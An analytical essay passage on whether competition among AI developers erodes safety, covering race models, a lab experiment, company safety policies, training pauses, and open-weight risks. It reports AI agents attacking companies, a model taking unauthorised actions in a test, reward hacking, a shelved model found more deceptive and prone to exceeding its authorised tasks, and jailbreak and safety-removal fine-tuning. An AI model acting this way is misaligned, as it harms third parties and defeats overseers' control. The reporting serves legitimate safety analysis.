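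Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a developer will accept it. Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a racing developer, with 0.25% coming from getting its money sooner and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the prize. But each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it slows down only if a month's delay reduces the hazard by about three times as much, or 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all three developers arrive together and one of them still gets the prize, so speed no longer improves anyone's chances. The rule also takes account of the whole hazard. It therefore keeps slowing the developers down as long as another month reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

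The results are very different:

| What the developers do | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 18 months | 75% |
| One adopts the common-rule share; two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the two racers | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% each | 30 months | 47% |
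| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% each | 69 months | 6% |

If every developer also devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe under the best common rule would fall to 4.1%.

A share of 0.06% would nearly halt capability research. Development still finishes in 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, giving them nearly 3,000 times as much by the end. The rule with a maximum delay of 12 months is closer to what most advocates of pacing have in mind, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

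In Gan's example, a developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the best common rule would bring, because the other two still compete for the prize and create danger. They slow down a little here, but might speed up if the prize were smaller compared with the value of their existing businesses. This weakens the hope that one careful company's example will be enough, although the model leaves out safety techniques that rivals might copy from that company.

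### Publishing everything, and auditing safety

The race disappears in Gan's model if every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody can get ahead, so speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research also moves all three developers forward together and adds to a danger they all share, so its effects on time and danger stay in proportion. Each developer therefore wants the pace the common rule would set, and the takeoff again takes 69 months.

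Bostrom feared the opposite, that sharing would produce more close competitors and leave less time for safety. The difference is that Gan's developers never stop sharing. A developer that could add private research to the published work would have a lead worth racing for. Gan acknowledges this, and adds that a delay in publishing would restore part of the contest and that foreign rivals could use the findings too. Releasing the weights of last year's model, or of any model weaker than the developer's best, would therefore not remove the incentive to race.

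Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could lead developers to put more effort into safety, but in the model they then race harder and lose part of the benefit. Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work. The audits might also make pacing easier, for the reason Fudenberg and Koh give, if rivals could see the results, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

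Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interested companies can sometimes keep to one. Their assumptions explain much of the disagreement. Real developers can respond when a rival breaks the pledge, but those in Gan's model can't, because they choose a speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a cheater by racing, but there are only two companies, fewer than in the real industry.

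### Where the numbers come from

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. The race's 18-month length, the 75% and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that the model would produce that result. The model's contribution is a comparison between racing and slower alternatives.

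That comparison depends on the level of danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the best common rule reduces it to 3.8%. This is still a large reduction, but it is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, or the takeoff would take less than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes developers choose the 50% share that Gan assumed. Both cases are plausible. Surveys of AI researchers give median chances of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the takeoff range from 9 to 18 months. A short takeoff doesn't rule out a race. With the original reward for speed and a takeoff that would take 12 months at the 50% share, developers put everything they can into capability research.

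Gan's case for delay also depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. If safety knowledge did not improve, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, so the racers would not slow down and the common rule would not require them to. Someone who doubts that current safety research is making progress should therefore doubt Gan's case, unless the extra time would serve some other purpose.

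### People playing a race

These models assume that companies work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead studied how people behave. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant represented a company racing against one other company.

In each round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could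 still lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

The design follows a model in *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). They found that short races for a very large prize create a dilemma only at intermediate levels of risk. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off developing unsafely if the risk is below 33%, and developers choose safety on their own if it is above 78%. Between those levels, they would all be better off if everyone developed safely, but they end up developing unsafely.

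The participants were less sensitive to risk than this suggests. In the 90% version, two players could expect to earn about 7 units each if both always chose Unsafe and 59 each if both always chose Safe. Yet from the second round on, participants in that version chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same as in the 60% version and compared with 64% in the 10% version. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to take risks in a separate gamble would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

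The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers devised later. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.048). In an analysis that left out the player's first choice in the game, the increase was 27% and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results are weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

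The evidence that players copied their rivals is better. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that chance would rise to about 65% to 70%. But the effect was smaller in the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, and it just missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

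### From players to companies

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group playing alone. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who fell behind, so players who were behind may have differed from those ahead in other ways. Even the comparison between levels of risk is uncertain, because the versions ran at different times with different people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

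Players in the game who took risks endangered only themselves, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else. The players were anonymous strangers with a few pounds at stake, and they had no employees, regulators or reputation to consider. A company's leaders have much more to lose, more time to think and many ways to communicate with their rivals. These differences could make them more or less cautious than the players.

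Role-playing exercises include more of this detail. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players acted out races between companies and states, and they struggled to cooperate. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and eventually agreed on treaties with strict verification. Such exercises can reveal obstacles that a mathematical model leaves out, but the results depend on how the organisers describe the world and what the players already believe about AI.

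Simple laboratory games are more useful for testing one part of an argument at a time. For example, researchers could let some pairs see each other's choices immediately and others only after several rounds, and put both players at risk whenever either makes an unsafe choice. That would test Fudenberg and Koh's claim that people find it easier to hold back when they can see what their rivals are doing. Researchers still wouldn't learn how dangerous a real AI company thinks its next model is, or how much it expects to gain by releasing that model first.

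## What developers have done under competitive pressure

No one can observe how a developer would have acted without rivals. One that rushed its tests might have done so even as a monopolist, and one that paused might have paused for longer if no rival had been close behind. The record can still show how developers explain their choices, and whether something other than competition explains those choices just as well.

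### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check its models for dangers. Eight people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper, which also reported that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them called the new schedule reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. A test lasting a few days could easily miss such abilities.

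The newspaper linked the cuts to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI gave another explanation the same month in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, saying that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests that could keep up. A small improvement to a familiar model plausibly needs less testing than GPT-4 did. But competition is one reason to release improvements so often, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule it out as a cause of the cuts.

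### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

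Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products, which it was competing hard to sell. But ChatGPT's popularity had also left OpenAI short of chips, and a monopolist with a popular product would also have had to choose between giving chips to users and giving them to researchers. Office politics may have mattered too, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI could also have planned to use most of the 20% later, since less than one of the four years had passed, but that doesn't fit well with its decision to close the team.

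### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety rules take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax those requirements. It wrote that it "may adjust" them if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

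*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions the company attached to any adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also "still keep safeguards at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. When OpenAI assessed its Astra model in September, it still referred readers to the 2025 version. It doesn't appear to have used the clause allowing adjustments, and it required stronger safeguards for Astra.

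Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures described there might depend on whether others in the field did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk.

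That reasoning relies on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing tools already pose. The reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get a rival's model to write attack software, they will use that model when Anthropic's refuses, so the refusal prevents little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that escapes from OpenAI's computers adds its own danger, however careless other companies have been.

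These clauses are direct evidence that developers expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards. They also create a risk that a single reckless release could lower the standard for every developer, if each only has to be a little more careful than the least careful one.

### Anthropic's change of policy

The clearest case is Anthropic, which dropped a conditional commitment to pause training when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the first version, from 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

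Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

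Anthropic has given the same reason elsewhere. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Yet Anthropic relaxed the rule because of what competition might do later, and admits in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

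Measurement problems also played a part. Anthropic loosened several details of its policy in 2024 because it found that tests fixed in advance went out of date, and it still describes its threshold for automated AI research as hard to put into practice. A developer without rivals would have the same problems. They explain why Anthropic replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a more flexible demand for strong arguments, but not why a duty to pause should depend on who else is competing.

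Critics disagree about how serious the change is. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of firm commitments but thinks it is more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic's employees had never described the old promise as depending on other companies.

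### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's current policy contains two commitments to delay, and both depend on rivals. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The main way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the models are safe, Anthropic will match them, delaying development until it does.

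These commitments may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". But Amodei himself writes that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that it is far ahead. It is also unlikely to have strong evidence that all its rivals are safe. In September, for example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) as something to aim for.

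The most likely situation is therefore a close race in which no developer can show that its models are safe, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require a delay in that situation. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. This approach resembles Armstrong's model, in which the leading developer is as careful as its lead allows.

The new policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic also sets public goals for safety research, and finished one almost three months early. By October it had built an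 automated system to search for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Competition has evidently not stopped this kind of work, which doesn't require the company to hold back a model.

### Training pauses after the Hugging Face attack

The events of summer 2026 are the best evidence that developers can slow down without a common rule. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

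The new precautions also used resources that could have gone into making models more capable. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By late September, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training to safety. It had also stopped training its latest models again, and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

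Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause, so OpenAI could not have relied on any public promise from its closest rival.

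Both companies had selfish reasons to stop. A model that attacks strangers can bring lawsuits and new regulation, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Reinforcement learning had also taught their models to chase high scores in unwanted ways, which makes a product worse. The pauses suggest that developers will slow down when much of the harm from an accident would fall on them. They are weaker evidence of how developers will respond to dangers that fall mainly on other people or have not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

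The August pause was also short enough to do little commercial damage, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

Competition may have helped cause the accident, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, blamed a flawed testing procedure that the company has since dropped. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had that July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

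### A shelved model and a six-week delay

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

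This is stronger evidence than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned release after its own tests rather than after a public accident. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want a deceptive assistant. It had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have held the model back if a rival had just overtaken the company.

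Anthropic has since delayed a model at an earlier stage. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it could make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic may extend it in January. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved.

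Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, but investors don't seem to have minded. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show why, but the rise would be surprising if investors thought the delay would make Anthropic lose its position. The company was also facing protests outside its headquarters and public criticism from safety researchers, so the delay may have helped its reputation.

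In the same essay, Amodei says he wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The company may simply be testing the idea cautiously, but the gap is what one would expect from a developer that would accept much more delay if its rivals had to accept it too. Its behaviour in June fits the same pattern. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown and a few days later released Claude Fable 5, which led every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

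### Revenue Anthropic gave up

In a February 2026 statement about a dispute with the US defence department, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The figure comes from Anthropic, and nobody has checked what the customers would have spent. A ban on Chinese companies is also an odd example of resisting competitive pressure, because it makes it harder for rivals to distil Anthropic's models. The ban shows that the company will give up money for a purpose it believes in, but not that it will let a rival get ahead. The delay to the first version of Claude in 2022 is a better example of that, but Anthropic was then a small research company with no product to defend.

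### Practices that spread

If the argument for a race to the top is right, we should see rivals adopt a careful company's practices. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies.

The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing developers to adopt safety policies. The British government had asked leading developers to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023. Some of the pressure now comes from laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI publishes a separate document explaining how its practices meet their requirements.

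It is also hard to tell why OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced monitoring tools in 2026. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from a test, and alerts a person. Both companies also asked METR to review their incidents. One may have copied the other, but they had similar accidents and would probably have reached similar solutions anyway.

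Anthropic has put part of the race to the top in writing. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar cost, it promises to make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This supports the earlier suspicion that cheap practices spread more easily than expensive ones. Loopholes can spread too. OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic published its footnote, though both companies could have thought of it independently.

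### What employees and an outside evaluator say

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signers see the companies' decisions from the inside, so their view deserves weight, but it is also convenient for company employees because it puts the blame on competition.

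If competition were the only obstacle to caution, developers should welcome rules that also bind their rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that, according to New York legislator Alex Bores, OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company might reasonably prefer one national rule to many different state ones. But resisting an audit that its American rivals would also face suggests that some of its reluctance has other causes.

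In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

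The report does not give the number of people who hold these fears, and its evidence about competition is mixed. Both companies have kept the models from the public, which a company desperate for customers might not do, but they built the models before they knew how to control them. Keeping the models private may also reduce the danger to the public without slowing the race, because the companies can still use them for research.

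METR examined how well Anthropic understands such dangers. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive faults in their aims that it had failed to notice. It listed several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. In its October review, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from such faults was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

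A company in less of a hurry might have produced a better report, but more time might not have been enough, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is safe. Anthropic also let METR see and criticise evidence that it had withheld from the public, which is evidence that competition does not drive out all caution. METR's finding is still worrying because, if limited ability is the main protection, that protection weakens with every improvement in the models, and competition pushes developers to improve them quickly.

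### Where competition made inspectors lenient

Other industries have many more firms than AI does, so researchers can compare firms that face more competition with firms that face less. In many parts of the United States, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested, often at private garages. A garage that passes a car that should fail breaks the law but pleases the driver, and everyone else breathes the pollution.

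Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. After adjusting for differences between the cars, they found that garages with more competitors had higher pass rates. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gave them a financial reason to be lenient. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, had found that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

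The data can't show directly that any particular car should have failed, and garages don't choose their locations at random. But customers' behaviour supports the explanation that garages competed by being lenient. Limits on what garages could charge probably strengthened the effect, because a garage that can't compete on price has to attract customers in some other way.

### Where safety survived competition

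US airlines are the best-known case of competition increasing without an apparent loss of safety. The government began lifting its controls on fares and routes in 1978, and new airlines entered the market. The accident rate continued to fall, although many people had expected airlines to cut spending on maintenance. Rose (1992), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the research and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall.

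Competition may still have done harm, because aircraft and air traffic control were also improving, and flying might have become even safer without competition. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, but the finding suggests that competition is most dangerous when it leaves a company short of money.

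*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that an airline's shares lost only about 1% of their value on average after a serious accident, far less than the accident cost society. So fear of losing customers was probably not enough to keep airlines safe. The government had stopped regulating prices and routes but still regulated safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration could ground an airline.

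AI has something in common with each industry:

| | Emissions testing | Airlines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers want | A pass, even if the car is dirty | To arrive alive | Reliable answers, but often fewer restrictions |
| Who suffers when safety fails | Mostly other people | Mostly customers and crew | Both |
| How easily people can trace the harm | Hardly ever | Usually, after an investigation | Sometimes |
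| Who can stop an unsafe firm | State regulators, who see few of the tests | A national regulator with long experience | Governments, with few settled rules |

When an AI system's faults hurt its paying customers, such as when an agent deletes their files, developers are more like airlines, and competition may even improve safety. When customers want something that endangers others, such as unrestricted help with hacking, developers are more like garages. AI differs from both industries because its worst accident could be much larger than any on record, so a developer can't learn from a long series of smaller ones.

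The outside evaluators who test AI models may be the closest parallel to the garages. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that fails too many models could lose business to one that fails fewer. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem, since it says the company should not choose reviewers whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, subject to its trust's approval, whereas an airline can't choose which aviation authority inspects it.

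## Whether wide release makes advanced AI more or less dangerous

The dispute over the danger of broad access is mostly about open weights, because a developer can still correct or withdraw a model it hosts.

### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models. More people can get the models, adapt them and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot take them back or see how people use them.

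Users can undo a model's safety training by training it further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor any reason to do this, and the concern is the smaller number of determined attackers. Attackers may also be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones.

Closed models are not perfectly safe either. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But because these models are closed, xAI and Google can block a method once they know about it.

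### How much danger a release adds

Some developers' safety rules already take account of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing tools pose. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it, and apply them to the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. **Name the threat.** A lone hacker, a criminal group or a government uses a model to search software for flaws automatically.
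2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automatic tools for this. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and add layers of protection so that one flaw is not enough.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot such attackers, because defenders make the same requests.
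5. **Ask how easily defences can improve.** Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders must continue to have better tools and invest in using them, and more capable models must not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They followed the same steps for fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion, because open image generators had already produced huge numbers of such images, the models could run on a phone, and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had not completed the analysis. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with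 existing tools.

Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers use it one after another. Suppose ten companies each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they added 40 points. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every new model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, though a company could fairly complain that withholding its model would not remove the tools released since that date.

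### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI conducted the most detailed public study of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, when it tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no requests, which did not make it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at either biology or hacking.

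They compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On four tests of relevant knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On a further set of tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model that could search the web. The altered gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. The hacking version also fell short of o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field.

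Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated what gpt-oss added, because they didn't give the rival open models the same extra training. But they used written tests, and a good score on those doesn't show whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release.

The study's age is a more serious limitation. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. A year later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released five months after ChatGPT Agent. A model's overall ability can differ from its ability in biology, but open models have probably now reached the level at which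 OpenAI thought its own models needed stronger safeguards.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this doesn't show how much its answers would help an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people little more access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did, and noted that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. Those models were much weaker than today's. There is little public evidence on how much the newest open models would add, since most of the detailed tests published in 2026 were about hacking.

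### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove safeguards that a developer adds after training, the developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models had much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also withstood attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand.

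A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. An attacker would then have to find the right documents, which wouldn't be necessary with a model trained on them. The models were small by current standards, and a much larger one might be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

OpenAI tried a milder version of this filtering with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biological sources and found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the reduction. This is compatible with the result from stricter filtering, because a model can learn a fact from half as many examples but not from none. Filtering is much less promising for hacking. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it, so a model that knew nothing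 about attacks would be poor at defending software.

### What open models can now do to software

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open and closed models on the same hacking tasks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Moonshot's new model was far behind the best American ones. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that by December an open model had caught up with at least one restricted model.

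The table includes these results and Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Open-weight model | Task | Result | Closed models on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Reached step 11 on average | Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got about as far |
| Kimi K3 (July) | The same attack | Reached step 17 on average; finished in 1 of 10 attempts | The best American models reached step 28.5 on average |
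| GLM-5.3 (August) | ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks | 54% | Claude Mythos 5 scored 78% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (late 2026) | An attack on a newer simulated network | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Claude Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 |

AISI judged Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, and ten attempts are too few to show that it is better. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI warned that the results don't necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

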